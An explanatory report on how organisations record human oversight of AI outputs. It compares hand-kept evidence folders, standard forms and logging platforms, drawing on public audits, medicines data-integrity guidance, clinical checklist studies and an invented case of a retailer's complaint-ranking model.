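# Keeping records of AI oversight: evidence folders, standard forms and automated dashboards

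## What is an oversight record, and what must it answer?

Organisations use AI models to sort job applications, draft letters, summarise medical notes and rank complaints, and many assign people to check what the models return. An oversight record is any record meant to show that a person checked, changed, approved or stopped what an AI system did. It may be an e-mail, a signed form or a line in a database. The prompt is what a person or software sends to the model, and the output is what the model returns.

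The reviewer is the person who checks an AI system's outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer's work as a loop of monitoring outputs, assessing whether one carries a risk, deciding what to do, and intervening. In one of its examples, a radiologist finds that an AI tool has misread a head scan, judges the mistake a danger to the patient, and changes the tool's report. An intervention is anything a reviewer does to an output, whether that is to approve, edit, reject, escalate or stop it. An override is an intervention that replaces the system's output with the reviewer's own decision, as the radiologist's did.

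A letter approved without changes looks exactly like one that nobody read, whereas an edited letter differs from the model's draft. Without a record, an outsider cannot tell whether the reviewer carefully agreed with the draft or neglected to check it. Gaube and colleagues therefore want the reviewer's decision documented together with its rationale.

### Who reads the record

People read oversight records after the fact, and they need different things from them. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's idea that somebody always owes an account to somebody else, and that what the account must contain depends on who receives it. A manager reads oversight records to learn whether the model needs new instructions. An internal auditor wants to know whether staff followed the procedure. A regulator may ask for one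 file out of thousands, and a court will look for the grounds on which somebody acted at the time. The person affected mostly wants to know what happened and how to contest it.

Keeping everything does not serve all these readers, because material kept without a clear purpose can bury the relevant part. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", in which records are missing because the people who build and run a system do not think to write down what later turns out to matter.

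In a recent American lawsuit, a court was in the position of the later reader. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the US government, terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants worth over $100 million. McMahon, the federal judge in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), recounts that one staff member had given ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked the same question about each, whether the project related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The answer had to fit into 120 characters.

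The government first gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. None of them showed who had applied which criteria, or that anyone had used AI. The judge ordered the government to supplement the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. The agency's acting chairman, whose name appeared on the termination notices, testified that he had not known about the use of ChatGPT. He had let DOGE staff use his name, and they typed his signature.

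According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, McMahon ruled against the government on constitutional grounds and for lack of legal authority, not for bad record-keeping, and the dispute has since gone to a federal appeals court. The record-keeping is still troubling, because the evidence existed all along in spreadsheets and e-mails outside the first 27 documents. The notices were the one thing every grantee received, and they carried the name of a man who had not made the decision.

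### Folders, forms and platforms

Organisations keep oversight records in three main ways, which differ above all in who writes the record and when.

The simplest kind of oversight record is the evidence folder. Staff collect notes, e-mails, screenshots and sign-offs by hand and file them. The reviewer or a colleague writes the record when they find time, which may be the same afternoon or the week before an audit.

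A standard form is one template for every review, with fields the reviewer must fill in before submitting it. The reviewer still writes the record, normally at the end of the review, but answers questions that someone else chose in advance.

A logging platform is software that automatically records prompts, outputs and reviewers' actions as they happen. An engineer chooses beforehand which events to capture, and the record includes a reviewer's reasons only if the reviewer types them in. The platform can also supply data to a governance dashboard, which displays figures computed from oversight records, such as the share of outputs that people reviewed.

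When a record is written matters a good deal. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, takes this point from American administrative law, where courts judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies afterwards. A record written a month later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. This favours the platform over the folder, though not decisively, since a prompt record can still be false, and Brandes concedes that a false record can pass every mechanical check.

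### Approving a system and reviewing an output

"Approval" can refer to two easily confused acts. Before a system goes into use, a committee may examine test results and permit staff to use it. Once it is in use, reviewers approve or change individual outputs. One committee decision can cover a hundred thousand outputs that nobody has read.

A record of the committee's decision therefore cannot replace a record of review. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, makes the same distinction for decisions about people in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Designing or building a system does not count as meaningful human involvement, because it happens long before anyone decides about a particular person. The reviewer has to step in while the outcome can still change, and the organisation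 should record how the reviewer took part.

The choice between folder, form and platform mainly concerns how to record single outputs. Approval records are still necessary, because a reader must know which model version, instructions and settings were in use when the model produced an output to understand it. A system-in-force record holds that information.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates the need for one with an imaginary bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank's investigators have to find out which version was answering customers in that channel, which prompt templates and settings it used, who had approved the release, and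 whether anyone had pushed through an emergency fix. According to Ojewale and colleagues, in many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and e-mail threads. They propose recording approvals and waivers in the same audit trail as the technical changes.

An oversight record needs more than the model's name, because a name may not be tied to a fixed version. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, includes an experiment that repeated unchanged runs about five months later under a model name of this kind. The study could not separate the effects of different configurations from the effects of whatever had changed in the meantime. An investigator who knows only the model's name has the same problem.

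### The single-case test

How can an organisation find out whether its records are any good before a court does? Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes a simple exercise in The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (March 2026). Staff from several departments pick one recent case and try to reconstruct it from the records within a set time, in a form that an independent reader can follow from beginning to end. Bouzoukas calls this a proof drill; "single-case test" is the plainer name. The case file has to establish four things:

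- **What happened.** The file contains the input that set the process off, the system's output, the action that followed and any human edits, each with its time.
- **Which system was in force.** This is the system-in-force record, together with the approval of any material change.
- **What the outcome relied on.** The file identifies the main inputs that shaped the result and where they came from, so that a reader can verify them.
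- **Who was accountable.** It names the person responsible for review and escalation, and it includes the checks that took place, a snapshot of the monitoring for the period, and the reasons and approvals for later changes.

Only some cases involving AI need such a file. Bouzoukas counts a case as "AI-influenced" when a model's output changes its routing, its priority or another consequential step, compared with a baseline process. A model that only corrects the spelling of incoming letters would not meet this definition. The rule limits the paperwork, but which cases it covers depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model fails to flag a dangerous complaint. If clerks used to read every complaint and pick out the dangerous ones, the model has changed the outcome. If nobody did this before, the model has arguably changed nothing, and the rule does not cover the case. An organisation therefore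 has to write down its baseline before it can apply the rule consistently.

Bouzoukas suggests a 72-hour deadline as a useful starting point for some workflows, but says explicitly that it is not a universal benchmark. The deadline should vary with the risk and with what an oversight body can reasonably ask. A missed deadline points to a gap in the organisation's controls that someone should repair and retest, but it does not prove wrongdoing. Sensitive details may be redacted or summarised, provided a reader can still trace the evidence.

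Bouzoukas proposes all this by analogy with cybersecurity, where drills expose weaknesses that written plans miss, and reports no trial of the test on AI records. The test is also designed for supervisors. Brandes sets a standard that serves more readers. Someone with only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see what it may and may not be relied on for, work it out again (or learn why that is impossible), and challenge it. Bouzoukas's four requirements don't include explaining to affected customers how to challenge a decision, and an organisation that expects complaints from the public would do well to add this.

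### An invented case: the smoking charger

This invented case resembles a hypothetical that Bouzoukas uses. An electronics retailer has a language model rank customer complaints as low, normal or urgent. On a Friday, the retailer changes the model's standing instructions so that requests for refunds rank lower. At 09:10 the following Tuesday, a customer writes that a phone charger began to smoke on a bedside table, and asks for a refund. The retailer's software sends the model a prompt made up of the complaint and the standing instructions, and the model returns "low". At 11:10 a reviewer reads the complaint, raises it to urgent and passes it to the product safety team. Nobody is hurt.

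Before it had the model, the retailer handled complaints in order of arrival. The model's ranking changed this complaint's priority, so the case counts as AI-influenced, and the reviewer's action two hours later was an override. An investigator would have questions under each of the four requirements.

| What the file must establish | Questions about the charger complaint |
|---|---|
| What happened | What exactly did the customer write? What did the model return, and when? Who raised the ranking, and when did the safety team receive the complaint? |
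| Which system was in force | Which model version produced the ranking? Were Friday's instructions already active? Who approved them, and after what tests? |
| What the outcome relied on | Did the prompt contain the whole complaint or a shortened one? Did it include earlier complaints about the same charger? What did the reviewer consult before the override? |
| Who was accountable | Who was responsible for the low-priority queue that morning? Did anyone re-examine the instructions after the override? What did the retailer change, and who approved the change? |

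Software can record some of the answers automatically, especially the times, but not the reviewer's reason for the decision. The reviewer may have acted on the word "smoke" alone, or may have remembered another complaint about the same charger, which would matter far more to the safety team. Unless the reviewer wrote the reason down, the investigator has to rely on the reviewer's memory.

A complete file would confirm that Friday's change, the apparent cause of the low ranking, came four days before it. But as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge, an audit trail establishes the order of events without establishing that one caused another. To test whether the change caused the ranking, the retailer would have to run the complaint again under the old instructions, probably several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. It would also need access to the same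 model version.

It was also partly luck that the reviewer opened a complaint the model had ranked low. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on employers' use of automated recruitment tools, describes frequent evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. One manager had been trained to review every score but concentrated on the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. According to *Beyond accuracy*, oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. A ranking system determines much of that by itself.

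An investigator with a complete file on the charger would next ask what other complaints the model ranked low that morning and whether anybody opened them. The retailer's ability to answer depends on coverage, which is the share of relevant AI outputs that appear in its records. If it records only the complaints that a reviewer handled, the unopened ones will be missing.

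## What can a hand-kept evidence folder prove?

An evidence folder contains only what somebody decided to put in it. It is usually a shared drive with a subfolder for each case or month, where the reviewer or a compliance officer saves the papers. A careful filer starts each file name with the date of the event and the case number, so that the files sort in order, and keeps an index at the top of the folder. Each note should also give the date it was written, so that a later reader can compare it with the date of the event and judge how much the writer relied on memory.

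The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists the documents that the regulator's auditors want before they visit an organisation. The organisation enters a file name and reference for each. Most of the roughly ninety lines cover policies, job descriptions, minutes, contracts and risk registers. Others cover change logs, the results of accuracy and bias tests, and evidence of trade-offs that the organisation considered. Two lines, for a testing plan and testing reports, mention human review. An organisation could fill in the whole index without filing one case in which a reviewer checked an output. The list is sensible as a first request, because the documents help auditors decide what to ask for on site, but a folder built to match it would mostly document the system and its approval.

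A folder for a single case is different. For example, the reviewer of the charger complaint might start one on Thursday, two days after the override, because the product safety team asked for the background.

| Paper in the folder | What a reader can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's e-mail, Tuesday 09:10 | What the customer wrote, and when | Whether the model received the whole text |
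| The reviewer's e-mail to the safety team, Tuesday 11:10: "Smoking charger, please look today. I think we had another of these last month." | Who escalated the complaint, when, and one reason for it | Which earlier complaint the reviewer meant |
| A screenshot of the complaints queue, taken on Thursday | That the complaint is now ranked urgent | What the model returned, since the override replaced it on the screen |
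| The reviewer's note, written on Thursday: "Model ranked it low. Raised to urgent, fire risk." | How the reviewer describes the override | Whether the model really returned "low" |

No paper in the folder identifies the model version or Friday's instructions, and the e-mail in which a manager approved those instructions is still in the manager's mailbox. A single-case test therefore could not establish from the folder which system was in force. The most valuable sentence in the folder, however, is the reviewer's remark about last month. A form designer might well not have thought to ask for it, and by Thursday the reviewer had shortened the reason to "fire risk".

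### When a folder is enough

An organisation can start a folder the day it decides to keep one, with software it already has. Free text also lets a reviewer explain an unusual decision at whatever length it needs. A folder suits a small number of consequential decisions. An employer that consults a model in three dismissals a year can write two pages about each without using much staff time.

Many uses of AI call for even less. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), guidance for the state's own agencies, treats human review as satisfied when a responsible person confirms that an output is correct, fit for its use and something they will stand behind. For many cases, signing off a document or closing a ticket is enough evidence, and the guidance explicitly recommends this over a new logging system or a parallel audit trail. In its low-risk example, the reviewer scans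 the output and verifies the facts that would do harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and policy references. For repetitive work like reading scanned text, checking a sample may be enough. Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly that they are responsible for the output and for any errors in it.

A strength of this approach is that staff sign off documents under their own names when they release them, so the evidence is often better than a note written later to satisfy a policy. Oregon also wants each agency to set out beforehand what reviewers must check, who may review and who gives final approval, which gives the bare sign-off some meaning.

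A sign-off proves only that somebody released the document, not that they checked the amounts. For an internal summary with little at stake, trusting that they did is probably good enough. For uses an agency flags as higher-risk, the guidance requires more detailed review requirements and concrete safeguards, but it leaves the review log to the agency's judgement for every use. The retailer could not rely on closed tickets alone. A closed ticket would show that the reviewer dealt with the charger complaint, but not that the model had ranked it low, and the complaints stuck at the bottom of the queue would have no closed tickets.

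### A yardstick from medicines regulation

Drug manufacturers have long had to satisfy inspectors with records that staff fill in by hand, and their regulators have worked out what makes such a record trustworthy. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency sets out five criteria in the MHRA's *‘GXP’ Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), under the acronym ALCOA:

- **Attributable:** a reader can tell who produced the record.
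- **Legible:** the record is readable and permanent.
- **Contemporaneous:** someone made it at the time of the activity.
- **Original:** it is the first capture of the information, or a copy that somebody has verified as true.
- **Accurate:** it is correct.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) applies the same criteria to paper and software records, so a folder gets no allowance for being kept by hand. Neither the FDA nor the MHRA was writing about the review of AI outputs, so the criteria apply there only by analogy. The analogy is close because the MHRA also wants an outsider to be able to reconstruct what people did.

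By this standard, the reviewer's Tuesday e-mail is good evidence because it has a sender and a time, and the reviewer wrote it while acting. The Thursday note is attributable but was written late. The screenshot is an original record of Thursday's screen but doesn't show Tuesday's, so only the reviewer's word supports the accuracy of "low". The notices that ended the humanities grants would be worse evidence. The MHRA expects that an electronic signature can be applied only by its owner, but DOGE staff typed the chairman's signature.

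One of the MHRA's smaller rules would improve almost any evidence folder. When staff review data, they should state explicitly in the record whether they found issues, then date and sign it. If a letter was left unedited, an auditor can learn much more from a note saying "Checked the amounts and the delivery date, found nothing wrong" than from the letter itself. The note can still be untrue, and even a signed, prompt and legible one may record a poor review. The MHRA warns that controls on the integrity of data do not guarantee its quality.

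### How folders fail

In 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported on the Australian Taxation Office's AI records. The audit covered how the tax office approved and monitored its models, and included little about the review of single outputs. But the records were drafts, checklists, e-mails and sign-offs, which are the usual contents of an evidence folder. The auditors looked closely at 14 models that the tax office put into use between July 2023 and May 2024, and at an older group of models that assess claims for work-related expenses.

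Some of the tax office's papers were late. It completed a privacy assessment for the work-expenses models, with the required approval, about 11 months after the first model went into use. A draft existed before the launch, but the project's sponsor had not approved it, and the office noticed the gap itself. Because both papers were dated, the auditors could see the order of events, which undated notes would not have shown. The medicines regulators try to prevent late notes by practical means. The MHRA wants the official record within reach of where people work, so that nobody jots things down informally and copies them out afterwards. If a reviewer cannot write while working, a colleague may do it at the time, provided the record names both of them.

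Selective filing is harder to detect. The tax office produced 33 design papers for the 14 models, and the Australian National Audit Office found no evidence of approval for 15 of them. Yet staff had signed quality checklists stating that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted" before the models went live. The tax office explained that it finalises these papers on delivery and may record updates elsewhere, so the checklists were not necessarily false. Still, an auditor who received only the checklists would have seen a perfect record. Selective filing can happen without any intent to mislead, because a person assembling evidence naturally looks for papers that show the work was done, and an abandoned draft or a colleague's objection seems irrelevant. Drug manufacturers have to keep such material. Even when a laboratory has a sound scientific reason to discard a test result, the FDA expects the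 batch record to include the original result and the investigation that justified discarding it. The equivalent for AI oversight would be to file the model's first output with the reviewer's correction.

The tax office kept old versions of its code, but for one of its work-expenses models it had not documented which versions of outside software it used, and for two it had not documented why certain criteria carried the weights they did. The auditors concluded that the office might be able to reproduce a result and still struggle to explain it. A retailer that buys its model from a supplier is in a weaker position, because it may not have the old version to run. Somebody other than the reviewer has to file the version number whenever the model or its instructions change, because the reviewer cannot be expected to know it.

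The Australian National Audit Office also had trouble finding evidence. Records were so poor that it resorted to extracting the mailboxes of the officials concerned. For six of the 14 models, e-mails between the data scientists and the business areas were the evidence that anyone had reviewed and tested the work during development. Ojewale and colleagues imagined the same situation at their bank. E-mails are often excellent evidence by the ALCOA criteria because they are dated, attributable and written at the time, but they are of little use to an investigator who does not know whose mailbox to open.

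That dependence on individuals gets worse with time, because people change jobs and take with them the knowledge of where things are. The tax office's internal auditors told a committee in March 2022 that they had given advice on AI governance and identified gaps. When the national auditors asked for the advice, the office could not find it. Relying on one employee also removes a check on the work. In some instances, tax officials changed a model's code and then reviewed their own changes. An evidence folder has the same weakness when the reviewer alone writes, selects and files the papers.

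The most serious failure is one that leaves no record. A folder with 40 well-documented reviews may cover every output or only 40 out of 40,000, and its contents can't show which. More than 2,000 tax office staff were using approved generative AI tools, and by December 2024 the office knew of six breaches of its policy on them, all reported by the officials who had committed them. There may have been only six, but self-reports can't rule out others.

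Organisations often do not know how many AI systems they have, let alone how many outputs those systems produce. Queensland's transport department had no central record of the AI systems it used, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). A review by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, found that New York City still lacked a complete inventory in 2026 and relied on its agencies to report their own tools (covered in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

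One programme in the same Queensland department uses roadside cameras with image recognition to detect drivers who are holding phones or not wearing seatbelts. In 2024 the software made 208.4 million assessments. A contractor's staff reviewed 2.7 million of them and passed 137,000 to the state's revenue office, which issued 114,000 fines. From these counts, the Queensland Audit Office could see that nearly 99% of the assessments never reached a human reviewer. Even a complete folder of papers on the fines would not have shown this, because it would have held no record of those assessments.

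The retailer could partly check by hand whether any case files are missing. Somebody can compare the number of complaints its e-mail system received on Tuesday with the number of case files. The MHRA recommends the same sort of check for paper records, using bound notebooks with numbered pages so that an inspector can notice a missing page.

### Two readings of the same papers

Reviewers can reach different findings from the same records, even when the records are complete. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforces the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's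 staff reviewed the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, as Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

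The difference between the two reviews may have several causes, so it doesn't measure how much an unstructured review misses. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's technology office, so its reviewers lacked expert help as well as a procedure, and nobody tested what the workbook alone would have changed. The Comptroller's staff may also have had more time, or read the law more strictly. Their 17 findings are potential violations, which the department declined to investigate in full, saying it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Both teams were also reading companies' published documents, which is a different task from checking a model's output before it takes effect.

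The comparison shows that two teams can draw very different conclusions from the same material, and that readers could not have known this from the first team's conclusion alone. The Comptroller's staff found the discrepancy because the bias audits were public and they could repeat the review. An evidence folder allows a repeat review only if it contains the material the reviewer examined as well as the verdict.

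For the audit, the Comptroller's staff called the city's telephone line with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt add that most were not recorded in the system as complaints about such tools. The department's records also lacked details of what people had complained about and how their complaints ended. Officials reading these records would have seen very few complaints and might reasonably have concluded that there was little to complain about. The auditors could tell that complaints were missing because they had counted their own calls. The retailer could use the same method by sending a few invented complaints through the ranking system and looking for them in the folder a week later.

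## What do standard forms with mandatory fields add?

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had a workbook for checking bias audits but did not use it. An organisation can prevent this by not letting reviewers close a case until they submit a standard form. Every closed case then has answers to the same questions, whoever reviewed it and however busy they were.

Because every form has the same questions, staff can count and compare the answers. With folders, someone at the retailer would have to read every note to find out how often reviewers raised a "low" ranking last month. With forms, that person can sort a column, and can compare the weeks before and after Friday's new instructions. Staff also notice missing information while they can still add it. By the time the charger reviewer began collecting papers on Thursday, the model's ranking had already gone from the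 screen. Software that rejects forms with blank fields would have stopped the reviewer on Tuesday, while the complaint was still open.

Somebody still has to start the form, so complaints that nobody opens have no record. The retailer can partly fix this by having its software create a blank form for every complaint the model ranks. An unread complaint then appears as an unfinished form, which a manager can also count.

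### A form for the charger complaint

Every field takes up the reviewer's time, so each needs a justification. Brandes proposes testing each question by leaving its answer out of an otherwise complete record. If a reader can still understand, check and challenge the decision, the question is unnecessary. Brandes arrives at ten questions for decision records in general. The form below also has ten fields, but they are tailored to the retailer's complaints.

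| Field | Type | Entry for the charger complaint | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Complaint number, with a link to the e-mail | Pre-filled | Received Tuesday 09:10 | A reader can compare the other answers with the customer's own words |
| 2. Model's ranking | Pre-filled | Low | The override replaces it on the screen |
| 3. Model version and instructions | Pre-filled from a list that the system's owner maintains | Current version, Friday's instructions | The reviewer does not know them |
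| 4. Reviewer and time | Pre-filled from the login | Reviewer's name, Tuesday 11:10 | It ties the decision to a person and a moment |
| 5. Material consulted | Fixed choices | Full complaint | Some reviewers may look only at the ranking |
| 6. Intervention | Fixed choices | Edit (to urgent), escalate | Managers can count overrides |
| 7. Reason | Free text, compulsory only after an override | "Charger smoked on a bedside table. Fire risk." | A reader can judge whether the decision made sense |
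| 8. Similar cases known? | Yes or no; "yes" opens a text box | Yes: "Another of these last month, I think." | In the folder, this fact survived by luck |
| 9. Passed to, and received by | Fixed choice and a name, compulsory only after an escalation | Product safety team, colleague's name | Someone can check that the case arrived |
| 10. Anything else | Optional free text | Blank | The form's designer cannot foresee everything |

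A customer can challenge any ranking in the same way, so the form has no field for this. The retailer can print the procedure at the foot of the form instead.

Fixed choices are quick to fill in and easy to count, but they work only if the designer has foreseen the likely answers. Free text can record cases the designer didn't foresee, such as last month's charger, but somebody has to read it. Conditional fields, such as Field 7, open only after a particular answer, so reviewers don't have to write a sentence each time they agree that a late parcel is not urgent.

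Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must file a statement of reasons in a public database when they restrict a post or an account, and the database contains all of these kinds of field. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of platforms' moderation during an election, found that platforms met the formal requirements but often gave vague answers in the mandatory fields. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in the optional ones.

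Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms in the same database. The database's format has no place for four of Brandes's ten questions, including how to challenge the decision, and only two of the statements addressed any of those four in free text. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding. Still, the retailer should expect field 10 to stay blank most of the time. If it wants to hear about similar cases, it needs field 8.

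### Why a completed field may not be true

Software can check whether a reviewer has filled in a field, which Brandes calls conformance. Someone has to read the answer to judge its adequacy, meaning whether it is specific enough to use. Nobody can establish an answer's fidelity, meaning whether it is true, from the record alone. In the charger form, "Checked" in the reason field would conform but would not be adequate. If a reviewer remembered last month's charger but ticked "no" under similar cases to save typing, the answer would look adequate but be false.

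Brandes tested the limits of mechanical checking with 164 variants of three invented records. Each variant had a single defect and was checked against a machine-readable schema. The check rejected every variant with a missing mandatory field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the fields for the claim, the rule and the route for a challenge were empty. A stricter check could reject empty fields, but a hurried reviewer could pass it by typing a full stop in each one.

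Hospitals have used mandatory fields for years, and researchers have compared what staff entered with what staff did.

### Surgical checklists on video

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared the ticks a nurse entered in each patient's electronic record with video and sound from one operating room in Copenhagen. They filmed 47 gynaecological operations between August and October 2021 and could assess 45. They counted an item on the 28-item local checklist as done if at least one member of staff addressed it aloud at the right time.

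Staff completed an average of 89% of the checklist items according to the electronic records, but 47% according to the video. The final stage appeared in the records for 93% of operations but on the video for 80%, so at least six operations had a recorded final check that did not take place.

The gap of 42 percentage points overstates the number of false ticks. A nurse who silently read the patient's allergies could tick that item honestly, and the researchers would still count it as missed. They also rated most of the videos together rather than independently, and one room in one hospital is weak evidence of the gap elsewhere. But silent checking can hardly explain the missing final stages, and the staff had consented to the cameras, which probably made them more careful than usual.

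The blanks are informative too. In 14 of the 45 records, staff left much of the first stage unticked, mainly items that concerned the anaesthesia team. None of those 14 had a tick for the risk of aspiration (stomach contents entering the lungs), while all of the other 31 did. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, another study of gynaecological surgery, found the mandatory checklist in 93% of patients' charts but fully completed in only 22%. It cites Van Klei and colleagues, who found lower mortality around surgery when staff had completed the checklist (an odds ratio of 0.44) and no significant reduction when they had left it incomplete. Completing the checklist may not have caused the lower mortality, since staff may simply have more time to fill it in when an operation goes smoothly, but a blank was at least a warning sign.

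A hospital could raise that 22% to 100% by having its software refuse incomplete checklists. The mandatory fields would show staff what they had left out. Staff would then tick the remaining boxes, sometimes after doing the check and sometimes just to get on with the operation, and someone reading the form later could not tell which checks had been done.

### Reasons for overriding drug alerts

Drug alerts are closer to the retailer's situation, because a person responds to a warning from software. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the system shows an alert, and the doctor must choose a reason before going ahead. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Boston hospitals. From 2009 to 2011, prescribers there overrode 14,966 of 24,849 alerts. The researchers randomly sampled eight overrides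 from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all.

A prescriber could use the menu to promise to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, state that the patient had already taken both drugs together without trouble, say that there was no reasonable substitute, or choose "Other". Experts judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, and a pharmacist read the patients' notes for those 338 to see what the prescribers had done next. Prescribers had promised to monitor the patient in 121 of them, and the notes showed monitoring in 43 (35.5%). For 21 of the 35 promises to adjust the dose, the notes confirmed that the prescriber had done so.

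These prescribers may have been honest. They stated an intention when they prescribed, and the menu gave them no place to record later whether they had carried it out. An entry such as "Safety team will investigate" would also state only an intention, so the retailer's field 9 has a space for the name of the person who received the case.

Prescribers who chose "Other" were supposed to give a reason in free text, but only 18 of the 98 such overrides had one. The pharmacist found a possible reason in the notes for 70 of the remaining 80, so in many cases the prescriber may well have had a reason but not entered it on the form. The sample came from the prescribers with the most overrides, so its percentages do not describe prescribers in general.

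Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied a much larger set of records from two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Between June 2015 and December 2017, doctors there overrode 4.23 million of 4.45 million alerts. They had to pick a reason from a menu, but the menu included "No Overridden Reason Selected", which accounted for 37.7% of overrides. Another 43.4% were marked "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. So about four in five overrides had no usable reason. The system also held 13,461 free-text entries, of which 68% were nonsense such as "Gjgfh". The volume of alerts may help to explain this, as the software produced 323 for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for patients on the wards.

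Two pharmacists assessed 307 of the overridden alerts, spread across the different types, and considered 79% of the overrides appropriate. A worthless reason is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision, and auditors can't use it to find the bad ones.

None of these studies tested the review of AI outputs. The checklist was for a human procedure, and the alerts came from programmed rules. The studies still show that busy professionals complete fields without doing what the fields describe, but their results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the retailer's form.

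The evidence for algorithmic systems is weaker. In *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use such systems. 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. But 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade it. One described colleagues who altered information in bulk to fit their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

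### When only a rejection needs a reason

The UK's Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The ministry describes it as a set of business rules that recommend which immigration action an official might consider next, as quoted in an ICO decision on a freedom-of-information dispute. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year requesting documents about the tool. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the training materials mention deportations, bail conditions and applications under the EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens could stay after Brexit. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but can accept one without explanation. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

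This is a campaign group's reading of partly disclosed documents, and the Home Office has withheld exactly which actions the tool recommends. The group, Privacy International, complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool in August 2025. When it announced the complaint, it quoted lawyers for affected migrants, who said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. These accounts of how officials use the tool do not measure how the rule affects decisions.

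Suppose an official has forty recommendations to get through in a day and doubts ten of them. If each rejection requires a written explanation that takes six minutes, rejecting all ten takes an hour, while accepting them takes no extra time. The official will probably still reject the recommendations they are sure are wrong, but a backlog gives them a reason to accept the ones they are merely uneasy about.

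The records also become lopsided. An auditor can examine the reasons for every rejection but finds none for the acceptances, which include every case where the official missed a mistake. A low rejection rate may mean that the tool is accurate or that officials are avoiding the paperwork. Managers can also criticise an official for a poorly argued rejection, but they have no written reasons to criticise when an acceptance was careless.

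The drug alerts complicate this argument. Prescribers had to give a reason only if they overrode an alert, yet they overrode 60% of alerts in Boston and 95% in Saudi Arabia. But a prescriber who accepts an alert has to cancel or rethink the prescription, which is more work than picking a reason from a menu. A designer has to compare the total work a reviewer must do to agree or to disagree, including work outside the form.

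Asking about overrides first is also reasonable. They are often rarer than acceptances, they show where a system goes wrong, and an official who departs from a recommendation may be acting arbitrarily. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists a log of overrides with reasons as one way to meet its expectations. But it also calls for organisations to log the considerations behind reviewers' final decisions, which would cover acceptances.

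The charger form has the same flaw as the Home Office's rule. If the reviewer had agreed with "low", field 7 would have stayed closed, and the form would have recorded no reason for the most dangerous decision of the morning.

### A public form: the UK's transparency standard

Forms about whole systems have similar problems. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) explains a common template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024. A completed template describes a tool to the public but contains nothing about individual reviews.

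The template has two tiers, and organisations must complete both. Tier 1 is a summary for the general public, with the tool's name, a short description, a website and a contact address. Tier 2 covers who is responsible for the tool, any outside supplier, how the tool works, and its purpose and effects. According to the guidance, most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. They may first have to collect it from data scientists, lawyers and suppliers.

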